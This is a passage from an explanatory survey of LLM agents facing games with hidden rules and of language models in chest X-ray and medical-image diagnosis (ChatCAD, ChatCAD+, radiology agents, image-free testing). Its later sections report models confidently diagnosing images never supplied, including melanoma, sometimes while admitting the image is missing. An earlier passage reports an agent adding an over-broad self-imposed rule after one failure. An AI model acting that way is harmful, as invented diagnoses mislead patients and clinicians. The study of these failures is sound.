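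Other harnesses use the same method with other models. *Schema (2026)* describes one that has an agent write its theory of an unknown game as a program, test it and keep revising it. This harness solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, another benchmark with hidden rules.

ARC Prize doesn't regard the GPT-6 Astra result as proof of general intelligence, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has fixed rules and a definite goal. One well-chosen experiment can therefore establish a rule. In LiveCraft, which has an open world and tasks that can last for hours, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest overall score of the four systems.

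The style of these games is also familiar by now. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players and developers had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games by April 2026. The scores above come from a separate, semi-private set, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the rules. But OpenAI may have trained it on the public games or similar ones. If so, the model still discovered new rules, but it had practised on games of this kind.

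### One hidden rule that contradicts expectations

Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, did far worse when a game contradicted its expectations. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran it on a grid game with two rooms, a locked door, three keys and a box in the far room. The agent has 24 steps to lift the box. The red key matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes. After that only the green key works, and the agent isn't told about the change.

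Nothing else is unusual in the control version, but two harder versions each add a rule the model does not expect. The table shows the share of 120 episodes that Haiku 4.5 completed, first guided only by its own expectations and then as part of EvoBelief, a system that learns rules from experience.

| Version | Added rule | Own expectations only | With EvoBelief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | none | 49% | 81% |
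| Shut door | the box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0% | 78% |
| Two-step door | the right key only unlocks the door, and a second try with empty hands opens it | 1% | 80% |

In one episode of the shut-door version, an agent using the same model tried the red key, then the others, and opened the door on its fourteenth step. It then tried to lift the box three times but never tried closing the door behind it. In the two-step version, it unlocked the door and spent its remaining steps trying to walk through it.

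The drop from about half to almost nothing shows how much damage one unexpected rule can do, but the test exaggerates the damage in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose a step limit that leaves no room to discover the rule by chance. The version without EvoBelief also forgets everything between episodes, so it can't learn over the 40 episodes of a run. WorldEvolver, a rival system that keeps its experience, scored 0% and 12% on the two harder versions, which suggests that memory alone is not enough.

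EvoBelief stores rules as claims about what an action will do under certain conditions. When a prediction fails, or an open question affects the next decision, the system can use steps to run an experiment. A rule can guide later plans only after independent evidence supports it, and the system withdraws the rule if later evidence contradicts it. In one run, the blue-key rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, the system succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment confirmed the green key in episode 26.

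Without these experiments, the success rate on the harder versions fell to 0.4%, the same as with the model's expectations alone. Removing the requirement for independent evidence made almost no difference (68.3% against 69.6%), but a single observation is usually enough in a game with no randomness. The gain is better evidence about the method than about Haiku 4.5, because ordinary code infers the rules and schedules the experiments in this game.

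Stronger models cope better with rules that defy common sense. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average best score of 80.1 and GPT-6 Astra 76.2, against 34.0 for GPT-5 Mini and 84.3 for the best human player. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the top humans outperform the best agents holds for best scores, but Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 over all its attempts and the best human 53.5. The humans in this comparison were top performers chosen by their best scores.

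The agents in these games could also mislead themselves. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent running on Claude Opus 5 saw a single combination fail and added a rule to its own prompt to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

### Changing only the names

Renaming everything in a game while keeping its rules is an easier way to remove familiar cues. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the full rules of 35 games in a formal language, so the models did not have to discover them. The models had to work out the exact state of the game after five moves, once with the original names and once with each of three sets of replacement names. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

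| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Every model did best with the original names and worst with unrelated words such as "chair" or "forest". Świechowski and colleagues suggest that these words bring in meanings that conflict with the rules, which random strings do not. This is plausible, but they chose the words to be neutral, and nobody tested deliberately misleading words. The ranking of the naming schemes also depends on the measure. When partly correct answers earned credit, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the unrelated words than with numbered placeholders.

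One error case is clearer evidence that expectations can override written rules. The description of a trading game called farmers left out two commonsense rules, under which a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any other kind already held. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that the rules were missing, but it still applied them when it had to compute the next state.

A new description may not hide a familiar game from a model. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The games are equivalent because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. Most of the smaller models they tested named tic-tac-toe in the great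 majority of their reasoning summaries. Adding five to every number made the game much harder to recognize. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then named it in only 26% of its summaries but still chose a best move 99% of the time, while GPT-5 nano's share of best moves fell from 88% to 79%. Good play on a renamed game can therefore come from recall or from reasoning, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

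### When prior knowledge helps and when it misleads

Prior knowledge helps most when it matches the game, as with the original names in the general game playing study. Partly wrong knowledge can do little harm if ordinary play exposes the error. An agent that expects iron near stone soon sees that it lies somewhere else, which may be why new terrain hurt the Mars agents so little. An agent that expects the red key to work learns that it doesn't as soon as it tries the door, and Haiku 4.5 still solved half of those episodes.

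A false belief does much more damage when it also keeps the agent from testing it. An agent that thinks diamonds need an iron pickaxe won't try to mine them by hand, nor will it think to close a door in order to lift a box. More attempts of the same kind don't help, because they never produce evidence against the belief. This is why EvoBelief needed experiments, and why it makes sense for an agent to check its predictions against the game, as GPT-6 Astra did with its own programs.

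GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well it would handle a familiar game with altered rules. The ARC-AGI-3 games avoid familiar objects, so the model has less to unlearn than an agent in Mars, where trees still look like trees but may not give wood. *Learn2Play Bench* is closer to Mars in this respect, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1 on it over all its attempts. That is well below its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

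## ChatCAD, a language model added to chest X-ray software

Computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) software flags likely disease in medical images. It is usually an image classifier trained on many thousands of scans with known findings. For each new scan, the classifier gives every condition it covers a score between 0 and 1. The scores mean little to a patient, and a doctor still has to turn them into a report.

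*ChatCAD* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) passes the output of existing X-ray software to GPT-3 or ChatGPT, which writes the report and then answers the patient's questions. The language model receives only sentences about the X-ray, much as Voyager received a text description of the forest around its character. If the X-ray software makes a mistake, only the language model or a human reader can catch it.

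### From the image to the report

ChatCAD works in four steps:

1. A classifier called PCAM scores the image for five findings: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lung tissue), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).
2. A short program turns the five scores into text.
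3. A separate network, R2GenCMN, looks at the same image and drafts a report in the style of a radiologist.
4. The language model receives the draft and the text of the scores, with an instruction to revise the draft in light of "Network A", the classifier. It can then chat about the result.

Wang and colleagues also describe a third network that outlines diseased areas, but their test used only the classifier and the report network.

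The argument for this design is that each part can be changed separately. In an epidemic, a hospital could add a classifier for the new disease, trained on a few hundred cases, without changing the rest. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They also expected the language model to correct errors in the draft by reasoning over the outputs of several networks.

### One patient's scores in three wordings

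The program in the second step has three possible designs. The first prints the raw scores, after telling the model that a higher score means a higher possibility of illness. The second replaces each score with a phrase: "no sign" below 0.2, "small possibility" from 0.2, "likely" from 0.5 and "definitely" from 0.9. The third names only the findings that score above 0.5, or reports "No Finding" if there are none. For one patient in the paper, the scores came out like this:

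| Finding | Raw score | As a phrase | As a list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.189 | no sign | left out |
| Edema | 0.713 | likely | named |
| Consolidation | 0.479 | small possibility | left out |
| Atelectasis | 0.803 | likely | named |
| Pleural effusion | 0.702 | likely | named |

Given the raw scores, ChatGPT wrote that the image "shows findings of cardiomegaly with a score of 0.189", reporting a finding despite the low score. Given the phrases, it correctly wrote that there was no sign of cardiomegaly. But it also wrote that the patient was likely to have edema, atelectasis "or" pleural effusion, although the classifier had rated each of the three likely. Given the list, it named the three findings and added that they may indicate fluid in and around the lungs.

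All three versions also mention a right jugular catheter, no evidence of complications, and a radiograph otherwise unchanged from the previous one. These statements presumably come from the draft. The report network had no earlier X-ray to compare with, so "unchanged" is a hallucination, probably a phrase it picked up from the radiologists' reports it trained on. ChatGPT kept it every time. The third version adds three findings that the draft did not mention, and ChatGPT did not try to reconcile them with an unchanged radiograph.

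Another patient scored 0.178 for cardiomegaly, and from the phrases for that patient ChatGPT wrote that the heart "remains mildly enlarged with no sign of cardiomegaly". This is a contradiction, because cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. ChatGPT could have defined the word if asked, but here it combined the two networks' outputs without resolving the conflict. For the same patient, the list included consolidation, which scored 0.509, but left out edema, which scored nearly the same at 0.496.

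Wang and colleagues compared the three designs only by reading examples, and chose the list for their main test.

### Precision, recall and F1

The test compares the findings named in each generated report with those in the radiologist's report on the same image. Three measures are standard for this:

- Precision is the share of positive reports that are right. If 100 reports name edema and 60 of those patients have it, precision is 0.60.
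- Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system finds. If 80 patients have edema and the reports name it for 60 of them, recall is 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 in this example. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't earn a high F1 by naming every disease in every report.

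Wang and colleagues drew 300 cases from a public collection of chest X-rays taken at a Boston hospital, 50 for each of the five findings and 50 with no finding. OpenAI allowed about 20 ChatGPT requests an hour at the time, which ruled out a larger test. A program called CheXbert extracted the findings from both sets of reports. The table gives averages over the five findings.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
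| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CvT2DistilGPT2, a report network | 0.312 | 0.476 | 0.368 |
| R2GenCMN, the report network inside ChatCAD | 0.616 | 0.382 | 0.441 |
| ChatCAD with GPT-3 | 0.504 | 0.781 | 0.591 |
| ChatCAD with ChatGPT | 0.549 | 0.726 | 0.605 |

ChatCAD found nearly twice as many of the true cases as the better report network, but a somewhat larger share of its positive reports were wrong. That may be a good tradeoff when a radiologist checks the report, because it is easier to strike out a false finding than to notice a missing one. It is a worse tradeoff when a patient reads the report alone.

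The false positives are clearest for atelectasis. With ChatGPT, recall was 0.981 and precision 0.470, so the system missed almost no cases, but about 53% of the reports that named atelectasis were wrong about it. The published recall figures fit a sample with roughly 107 true cases, which is plausible because patients picked for one finding often have others. If so, about 223 of the 300 reports named atelectasis. A program that named it in every report would have had an F1 of about 0.53, which makes ChatCAD's 0.636 less impressive.

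### Classifier or language model

Wang and colleagues credited the improvement to the language model's reasoning. The first version of their paper could not support this claim because its results table had no row for the classifier alone. The report networks had learned only from images and written reports, while the classifier had learned from another 224,316 radiographs with a label for each disease. ChatCAD may therefore have outperformed the report networks just because it contained a good classifier.

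A reviewer for the journal that later published the paper pressed this point through three rounds, and the exchange is public in the *Peer Review File*. The first time the reviewer asked for the classifier's own results, Wang and colleagues answered a different question. The second time, they added the row. These are the F1 scores:

| Finding | Report network alone | Classifier alone | ChatCAD with ChatGPT |
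| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.561 | 0.310 | 0.627 |
| Edema | 0.348 | 0.591 | 0.534 |
| Consolidation | 0.205 | 0.460 | 0.440 |
| Atelectasis | 0.471 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.787 |
| Average | 0.441 | 0.562 | 0.605 |

When ChatCAD is compared with the classifier instead of the report network, its original gain shrinks by more than two thirds, to 0.043. That gain comes entirely from cardiomegaly. On the other four findings, ChatCAD matched the classifier on one and did worse on three. The reviewer had warned that it would be troubling if ChatCAD degraded the classifier's output, and on edema it did. Wang and colleagues nevertheless wrote that ChatCAD "significantly outperforms" both networks because of ChatGPT's reasoning, and the reviewer accepted the revised paper.

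The classifier was poor at detecting cardiomegaly, with a recall of 0.190, while the report network was fairly good at it. Taking cardiomegaly from the report network and everything else from the classifier, with no language model, would give an average F1 of 0.612, slightly above ChatCAD's 0.605. This comparison is a little unfair to ChatCAD because the rule was chosen after seeing the answers, but a hospital could find the same rule by testing both networks on its own older cases.

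Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT did more than pass on what it received. For every 100 patients with an enlarged heart, the report network found 53 and raised 37 false alarms, while ChatCAD found 60 and raised 30. Adding the classifier's positives to the report network's draft could explain the extra true cases but not the drop in false alarms, so ChatGPT must have removed some of the draft's mistakes. Wang and colleagues hoped for this kind of correction, but the results support it for only one of the five findings.

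### Larger language models

The best evidence that the language model helps is that larger models scored higher. Average F1 was 0.471, 0.508 and 0.591 with GPT-3 models of about 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The classifier and the draft were the same each time, so the language model must account for the difference.

It is less clear what the larger models did better. Nearly 40% of the smallest model's reports and nearly 15% of the middle one's had no meaningful content, but failing to write a report is little evidence about medical reasoning. Both models also scored below the classifier alone, so they were losing information that was in the prompt.

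The journal version added more models, again at a reviewer's request. LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.598, slightly above GPT-3, which is more than ten times its size. GPT-4 scored 0.613. Of the 13 language models in the two comparisons, seven did worse than the classifier with no language model. The better ones scored around 0.6, about what the rule without a language model would score. This pattern suggests that a good language model mostly avoids making the results it receives worse. There is little sign that the models' medical knowledge improved those results, but Wang and colleagues gave them little to apply that knowledge to, since the prompt contained no symptoms or medical history.

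CheXbert makes all these comparisons somewhat less reliable. Its developers trained it on radiologists' reports, so it may misread sentences about what "Network A" predicts. It also makes mistakes on ordinary reports, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

### From a balanced sample to a clinic

Precision depends on how common a disease is, so even a perfectly measured precision from this test would not apply in a hospital. Wang and colleagues chose cases so that each finding was common, but in most clinics each is much rarer.

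The calculation needs one more measure. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. Take software with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and give it 1,000 patients:

| | Half the patients are ill | One patient in 20 is ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms (90% of the ill) | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 950 |
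| False alarms (20% of the healthy) | 100 | 190 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 450 of 550, or 82% | 45 of 235, or 19% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The software is the same in both columns. A doctor who had read that its alarms are right 82% of the time would be badly misled in the second clinic, where four out of five alarms are false. An all-clear, however, becomes more reliable as the disease gets rarer. In the second clinic, 760 of the 765 patients the software clears are healthy.

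The same calculation for ChatCAD's atelectasis reports is rough because it relies on the estimate of 107 true cases. The specificity would be about 0.39. If one patient in 20 had atelectasis, only about 8% of the reports naming it would be right. The real figure could be higher, since many of the test patients without atelectasis had other lung problems, and healthy lungs may be easier to recognize as free of atelectasis. Raising the score at which the classifier reports atelectasis would also raise precision, but the classifier would miss more cases. A hospital would have to measure precision on its own patients.

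### What a radiologist and a patient would read

For the journal version, Wang and colleagues also paired 50 X-rays with both ChatCAD's report and the original radiologist's report, shuffled the 100 pairs, and had an experienced radiologist rate each from 1 to 5. ChatCAD scored 3.84 for appropriateness and the human reports 3.58, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). For conciseness, ChatCAD scored 3.40 and the human reports 3.48. These ratings are one radiologist's opinion, and a report can seem appropriate even if it names a disease the patient doesn't have.

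Two people also tried to tell which reports came from ChatCAD. The one with little experience of AI got 55% right, barely better than guessing, and the one with a lot of experience got 73%. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of clinical potential. But when a report reads like a radiologist's, the reader can't tell that it rests on a classifier's score. Wang and colleagues treated the phrase "Network A" as a flaw that a better prompt could remove, while the reviewer thought naming the network might be an advantage, since it lets readers trace a claim to its source. The reviewer's view seems right for a system with this many false positives.

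Wang and colleagues illustrated ChatCAD's advice to patients with a few conversations but did not measure its quality. In one, a patient who had trouble breathing got the sensible advice to seek medical attention as soon as possible. In another, ChatGPT explained that a severe pleural effusion can make a whole lung collapse, "known as pneumothorax". This is wrong because a pneumothorax is air, not fluid, between the lung and the chest wall. In a third, it described consolidation as a buildup of material that makes the lung tissue collapse, which confuses consolidation with atelectasis. One patient's report also described edema and effusions as new since the last imaging, although the system had not been given any earlier image.

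Wang and colleagues chose these examples to show the system's benefits. They acknowledged that they had not discussed the details of the paper with any clinical professionals, and a doctor would probably have noticed errors of this kind.

### What ChatCAD+ added

*ChatCAD+* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the system in three ways, each meant to tie the language model more closely to something outside it.

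ChatCAD+ first identifies the type of image so that it can send a dental X-ray to dental software and a chest X-ray to chest software. It uses BiomedCLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical space, to pick the written description closest to the image. On 3,120 images of nine types, it chose correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 86.3% for a general-purpose version. The sorting step worked well, but the system had diagnostic software for only three types (chest X-rays, dental X-rays and knee MRI), and Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of its reports only for chest X-rays.

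After the language model writes a preliminary report, the harness finds the three most similar reports by radiologists, and the model revises its own using them as references. Similarity depends on 17 disease terms. A term's weight in a report is its share of the report's words, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of all reports to reports containing the term, so rare terms count for more. One weakness is that "no effusion" and "large effusion" both count as a mention of effusion. Another is that the search starts from the preliminary report, so a wrong diagnosis will tend to retrieve reports about the wrong disease.

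The retrieved examples made the reports sound noticeably more like a radiologist's but hardly more accurate. On 1,000 chest X-rays, they raised the average F1 from 0.553 to 0.564 and BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording with the radiologists' reports, from 3.59 to 4.41. Zhao and colleagues also measured the three ways of presenting scores that the first paper had compared only by eye. Raw scores had the lowest F1, 0.502, compared with 0.557 for the list and 0.564 for the phrases.

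Zhao and colleagues tested nine language models. The examples improved F1 for eight of them, but only one gained more than 0.03. F1 fell from 0.532 to 0.525 for PMC-LLaMA, a model with extra medical training. They suspect that this training had weakened its ability to follow instructions. The other medically trained model, MedAlpaca, rose from 0.484 to 0.505. Both ended below most of the general models, which suggests that training on medical text was not enough for this task.

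To ground its answers to patients' questions in a checked source, ChatCAD+ looks things up in the Merck Manuals, a series of medical reference books. The model picks one of five topic titles, reads that topic's summary and section names, and then picks a section. If nothing fits, it goes back up a level. Zhao and colleagues tested this method on 2,190 questions about diagnosis and treatment from the Chinese medical licensing exam. They used two small open models because the repeated calls made ChatGPT too expensive.

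| Model | Answers correct | With the Merck Manuals | Similarity of explanation (ROUGE-L) | With the Merck Manuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGLM2 | 43.5% | 46.5% | 11.4 | 19.0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 45.8% | 47.2% | 14.9 | 19.3 |

Access to the right book added 1.4 to 3 percentage points. For ChatGLM3, the gain is about 31 questions, and chance could account for much of it. The explanations' ROUGE-L scores improved more, but ROUGE-L measures the length of the word sequence an explanation shares with the official one. A model that copies from a textbook will score higher even if it hasn't understood the question.

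Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and that the lookup corrects the reasoning. The test can't distinguish improved reasoning from better imitation.

In two of Zhao and colleagues' sample conversations, retrieval put the correct text in the prompt, but the answer was misleading because the model left out or changed an important part. One user asks which tests to have for knee pain. The retrieved passage, which is about injuries, begins with X-rays and includes rules for who needs one. The answer discusses MRI, angiography and nerve tests but not X-rays. They prefer it to ChatGPT's unaided answer, which they criticise as a long list that could cause anxiety and expense, but that list did include X-rays. Another user asks how to treat periodontitis, a gum disease. The manual recommends cleaning, a check after three weeks, and possibly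 antibiotics if deep pockets persist. The answer changes this condition to deep pockets that "are present" and gives a dose of amoxicillin.

### Agents that choose their own tools

ChatCAD always ran the same two networks in the same order. Since then, researchers have built radiology agents in which the language model decides at each step which specialised program to call. *RadAgents* (2025) describes one for chest X-rays whose tools include a classifier, a report generator, a model that answers questions about images, and programs that outline anatomical structures.

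An agent that chooses its own steps can make errors that a fixed pipeline can't. According to *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems for CT and other three-dimensional scans, an agent may pick the wrong tool, pass it the wrong parameters, run it on the wrong series of images, accept a faulty outline of an organ, or combine outputs that don't belong together. Most of these errors produce a plausible number and no error message, so an agent can easily miss them.

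The agent in *EviAgent* (2026) is the closest to ChatCAD. A classifier screens the X-ray, and the language model then investigates the diseases on the classifier's list, looking up each one and trying to locate it in the image. This can expose a false alarm, because a disease that no tool can locate is suspect. It does much less to catch a disease the classifier missed, because the agent never investigates it. With ChatCAD's classifier, such an agent would have started with about four out of five enlarged hearts missing from the list.

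*RadAgent* (2026), a system for chest CT, relies on cross-checking. Its instructions state that any tool may be wrong. The model must generate a preliminary report, confirm each abnormality with other tools and resolve contradictions by consensus. It must not ask the doctor for more information.

How much a second tool helps depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of a clinic where one patient in 20 is ill, suppose the agent reports a disease only if two tools agree, each with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If their errors are independent, false alarms per 1,000 patients fall from 190 to 38 and correct alarms from 45 to about 40, so about 52% of alarms are right instead of 19%. If both tools fail on the same patients, the second tool changes nothing. Real tools will fall somewhere in between, and their errors may well overlap a good deal,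 because developers train many of them on the same few public collections. The classifier in *EviAgent*, for example, learned from the same Boston collection as ChatCAD's report network.

In two other designs, separate software takes the measurements instead of the language model. In *CXReasonAgent* (2026), as in ChatCAD, the model doesn't receive the X-ray. It interprets the user's question and calls a program that measures the image by a fixed procedure, applies a clinical criterion and returns both the measurement and the conclusion. For an enlarged heart, the usual criterion is whether the heart is wider than half the chest. A doctor can check such an answer more easily than a score of 0.189. However, the agent handles only 12 diagnostic tasks for which its tools can extract the evidence reliably. *X-Ragent* (2026) describes a model trained to choose when to zoom in, outline a region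 or look up evidence, while separate software checks whether a valid measurement is possible before taking it. This check resembles the rule that kept Voyager from attempting buildings that its judge couldn't assess.

*EATS* (2026) adds a memory of past tool use to the agent MedRAX, so that experience with one X-ray can inform its choice of tools for the next. MedRAX reverses ChatCAD's arrangement by instructing its language model to examine the X-ray itself, rely on its own visual reasoning, and critically assess the tools' outputs as complementary evidence. This gives the model an independent way to notice a classifier's errors, provided it can read X-rays well enough to disagree for good reasons.

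## Language models that read medical images themselves

ChatCAD described X-rays to its language model in sentences, because the models of the time took only text. Current models accept the X-ray itself, so the errors of a separate classifier no longer limit what they can find. But their reports are harder to check, because they have no equivalent of ChatCAD's list of scores, which recorded what the language model had received. A current model that reports fluid around the left lung may have found it in the image, or may have reported it because the question and the patient's history made it likely.

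### How an image gets into the prompt

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. The encoder typically divides the picture into small squares and produces a list for each square that also reflects its surroundings. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 256 squares. A small network called the projector converts each list into the form that the language model uses for words. The resulting 256 image tokens go into the prompt with the question, and the model predicts its answer from all of them. A full-size X-ray is much larger than 224 pixels across, and shrinking it can erase a small finding, so many newer models use more tokens for each image.

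Training does not force the model to use the image tokens. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) calculate how much ignoring them raises the training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model overall by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A when the question Q is already known.

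Learning to read the image can reduce a model's training loss by very little. Suppose 95% of the training questions that ask "Is there a fracture?" have the answer yes. A model that ignores the X-ray and always gives yes a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.29 bits per question, so even perfect reading of the X-ray could reduce the loss by only 0.29 bits. If half the answers were yes, it could reduce the loss by a full bit. Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training sets contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

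### Scores that survive without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on picture quizzes from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has a short written case, one or more images and a choice of diagnoses. The models answered every question with the images and again without them. Clinicians also identified 175 NEJM questions that require the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

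| Questions | Images | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JAMA | with | 86.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| | without | 82.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 |
| NEJM | with | 80.9 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| | without | 67.6 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| 175 NEJM questions that require the image | with | 66.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| | without | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 |

GPT-5's score on JAMA fell by less than four points when the images were removed, so a high JAMA score is little evidence of skill at reading images. The small drop need not mean that GPT-5 did anything improper, because the written case often contains enough for a diagnosis and a doctor could use it in the same way.

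The 175 selected questions are more informative because their text contains almost no clues to the answer. Random guessing would score 20%, but all three models scored about 37% without the images. To find out why, Gu and colleagues replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. The original questions were probably in the models' training data, or the models had learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in such quizzes. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer, which would be the right behaviour in a clinic.

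Results on professional exams are similar. On the Japanese radiology board exam, o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's entrance exams for specialist training. Images helped, but the models still did worse on questions with an image than on the rest. Their odds of answering those questions correctly were about a third of their odds on the other questions when they received the image, and about a ninth when they did not.

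Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) measured the same effect more broadly in *Mirage*. They ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without any images. The medical benchmarks were at the upper end. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because guessing earns points. For example, VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 80% right with images and guesses at random without them would still keep 62.5% of its score.

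Asadi and colleagues published counts for three of the models on the other two medical benchmarks, which cover microscopy (MicroVQA) and expert-level medical questions (MedXpertQA-MM):

| Model | MicroVQA with images | MicroVQA without | MedXpertQA-MM with images | MedXpertQA-MM without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% |
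| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% |

They write that every model scored more without images than it gained from them on every benchmark. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, unless the counts come from different runs. Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores with images and the worst without them, though some of its low scores may come from declining to answer.

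Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without images. This eliminated 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, but many of those questions may have been sound. Each question has five options, so at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of them. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The procedure keeps only questions that the model answered wrongly from the text alone, so a low score on them is a poor measure of how well it reads images. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned tests only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

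Their most damaging result concerns ReXVQA, the largest public set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions and answers with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording and structure of the questions therefore contain enough clues to beat radiologists without the images, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence of superhuman skill at reading X-rays. The result doesn't show that the leading models ignore the X-rays.

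### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues tested how often models invent an image by asking them 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included instructions common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage and reserve "hallucination" for invented details about an input that exists.

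Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and a refusal to diagnose were among the most common responses, but invented diseases were more common in total, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this happens because pictures get into training collections for showing something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a given question is an abnormal one. A patient whose photo of a mole fails to upload could therefore be told they have skin cancer.

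How often a model diagnoses an image it never received can depend heavily on wording. In *Hearsay* (2026), Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of runs when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole" but no image was attached, and refused in 100% of runs when the phrase was "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 did not show this shift. Changing the patient's demographic details also changed the invented diagnoses. In the comparison where those details mattered most, 66% of Claude's fabricated responses included a prose statement that there was no image but still had the diagnosis field filled in. Hospital software that reads only that field would miss the warning.

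Damaged images cause similar problems. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) describes a test of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 256 photographs of the retina that it had read correctly before they were damaged. When the researchers added enough noise to reach the study's breaking point, the model still gave an answer for 166 of the photographs, and 97 of those answers were wrong. When they used blur instead of noise, it gave an answer for only 41. It essentially never declined to answer on photographs of skin lesions, whatever the damage.

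Ahmed and colleagues tried to train models out of this behaviour. They showed the models each training question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind, and taught them to decline the last three. Before training, the ten base models produced mirages for between 45% and 88% of invalid images. Afterwards, the range was 3% to 18%, and blank images no longer caused any. The remaining mirages came mostly from wrong images of the right kind, such as another chest X-ray. People also found these hard, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them. The trained models also began to decline valid images. When one model was trained four times with different random seeds, its rate of false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

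A harness can detect a missing file before the model runs, without any special training. If the X-rays of two patients are similar and get swapped, the image may not look wrong, so only software that checks whose image it is can catch the error reliably.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

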